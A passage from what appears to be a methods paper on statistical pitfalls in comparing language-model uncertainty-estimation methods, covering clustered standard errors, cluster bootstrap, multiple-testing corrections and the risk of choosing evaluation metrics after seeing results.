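where σ_D and σ_M measure how much the true difference between two methods varies from dataset to dataset and from model to model, and σ_R is the remaining variation. Treat each grading question as a dataset, and suppose that σ_D is 0.03, σ_M is 0.02 and σ_R is 0.04. The standard error is then 0.0098. Treating the 588 results as independent would give 0.0022, which is less than a quarter of that. Under these assumptions, the 588 pairs contain about as much information as 30 independent ones, and with 30 pairs a method has to win 70% of them for a significant sign test.

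Adding more prompts would hardly help, because it would reduce only the last term. Li and colleagues found that the methods' ranks varied most between questions, less between models and least between prompts, so new questions would add the most information. Even their 14 questions come from only five sources.

A simple remedy is to average each dataset's differences over models and prompts, then test the resulting values, one per dataset. With only four datasets, however, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a Wilcoxon test is 0.125, even if one method wins on all four. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six datasets. Another remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results, as Xia and colleagues did for their correlations.

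Resampling the questions within a dataset tests only whether a method's lead would hold on other questions of the same kind. A method can have a clear lead on TriviaQA by this test and still lose on most other datasets.

Large comparisons also produce false positives because they involve many tests. Fourteen methods form 91 pairs, and testing each pair on four metrics makes 364 tests. If all the methods were equally good, about 18 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Xia and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values of m tests and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A researcher who wants to avoid even one false positive needs a stricter correction, such as dividing 0.05 by the number of tests.

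### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

No correction can account for tests that go unreported. Suppose a new method is as good as four rivals, so it has a 20% chance of coming first on any one metric. If its developers compute three independent metrics and report the most favourable, the chance that they can report a first place is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers this figure, but researchers can also choose the number of bins for ECE, the range for PRR, the rule for joining the points of a rejection curve, and the correctness function. The joining rule and the choice between AURC and AUGRC have each changed which methods ranked highest.

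A team may drop ECE because its uncertainty score isn't a probability, or switch to PRR because AUROC shows no difference between methods. Either decision can be reasonable, but unless the team named its main metric before seeing the results, readers can't tell whether it changed metrics for these reasons or to get a better result.

Reporting every metric helps only partly, because researchers can still quote the best one in the abstract. Releasing the score and correctness label of every answer is more useful, because others can then compute any metric based on them.
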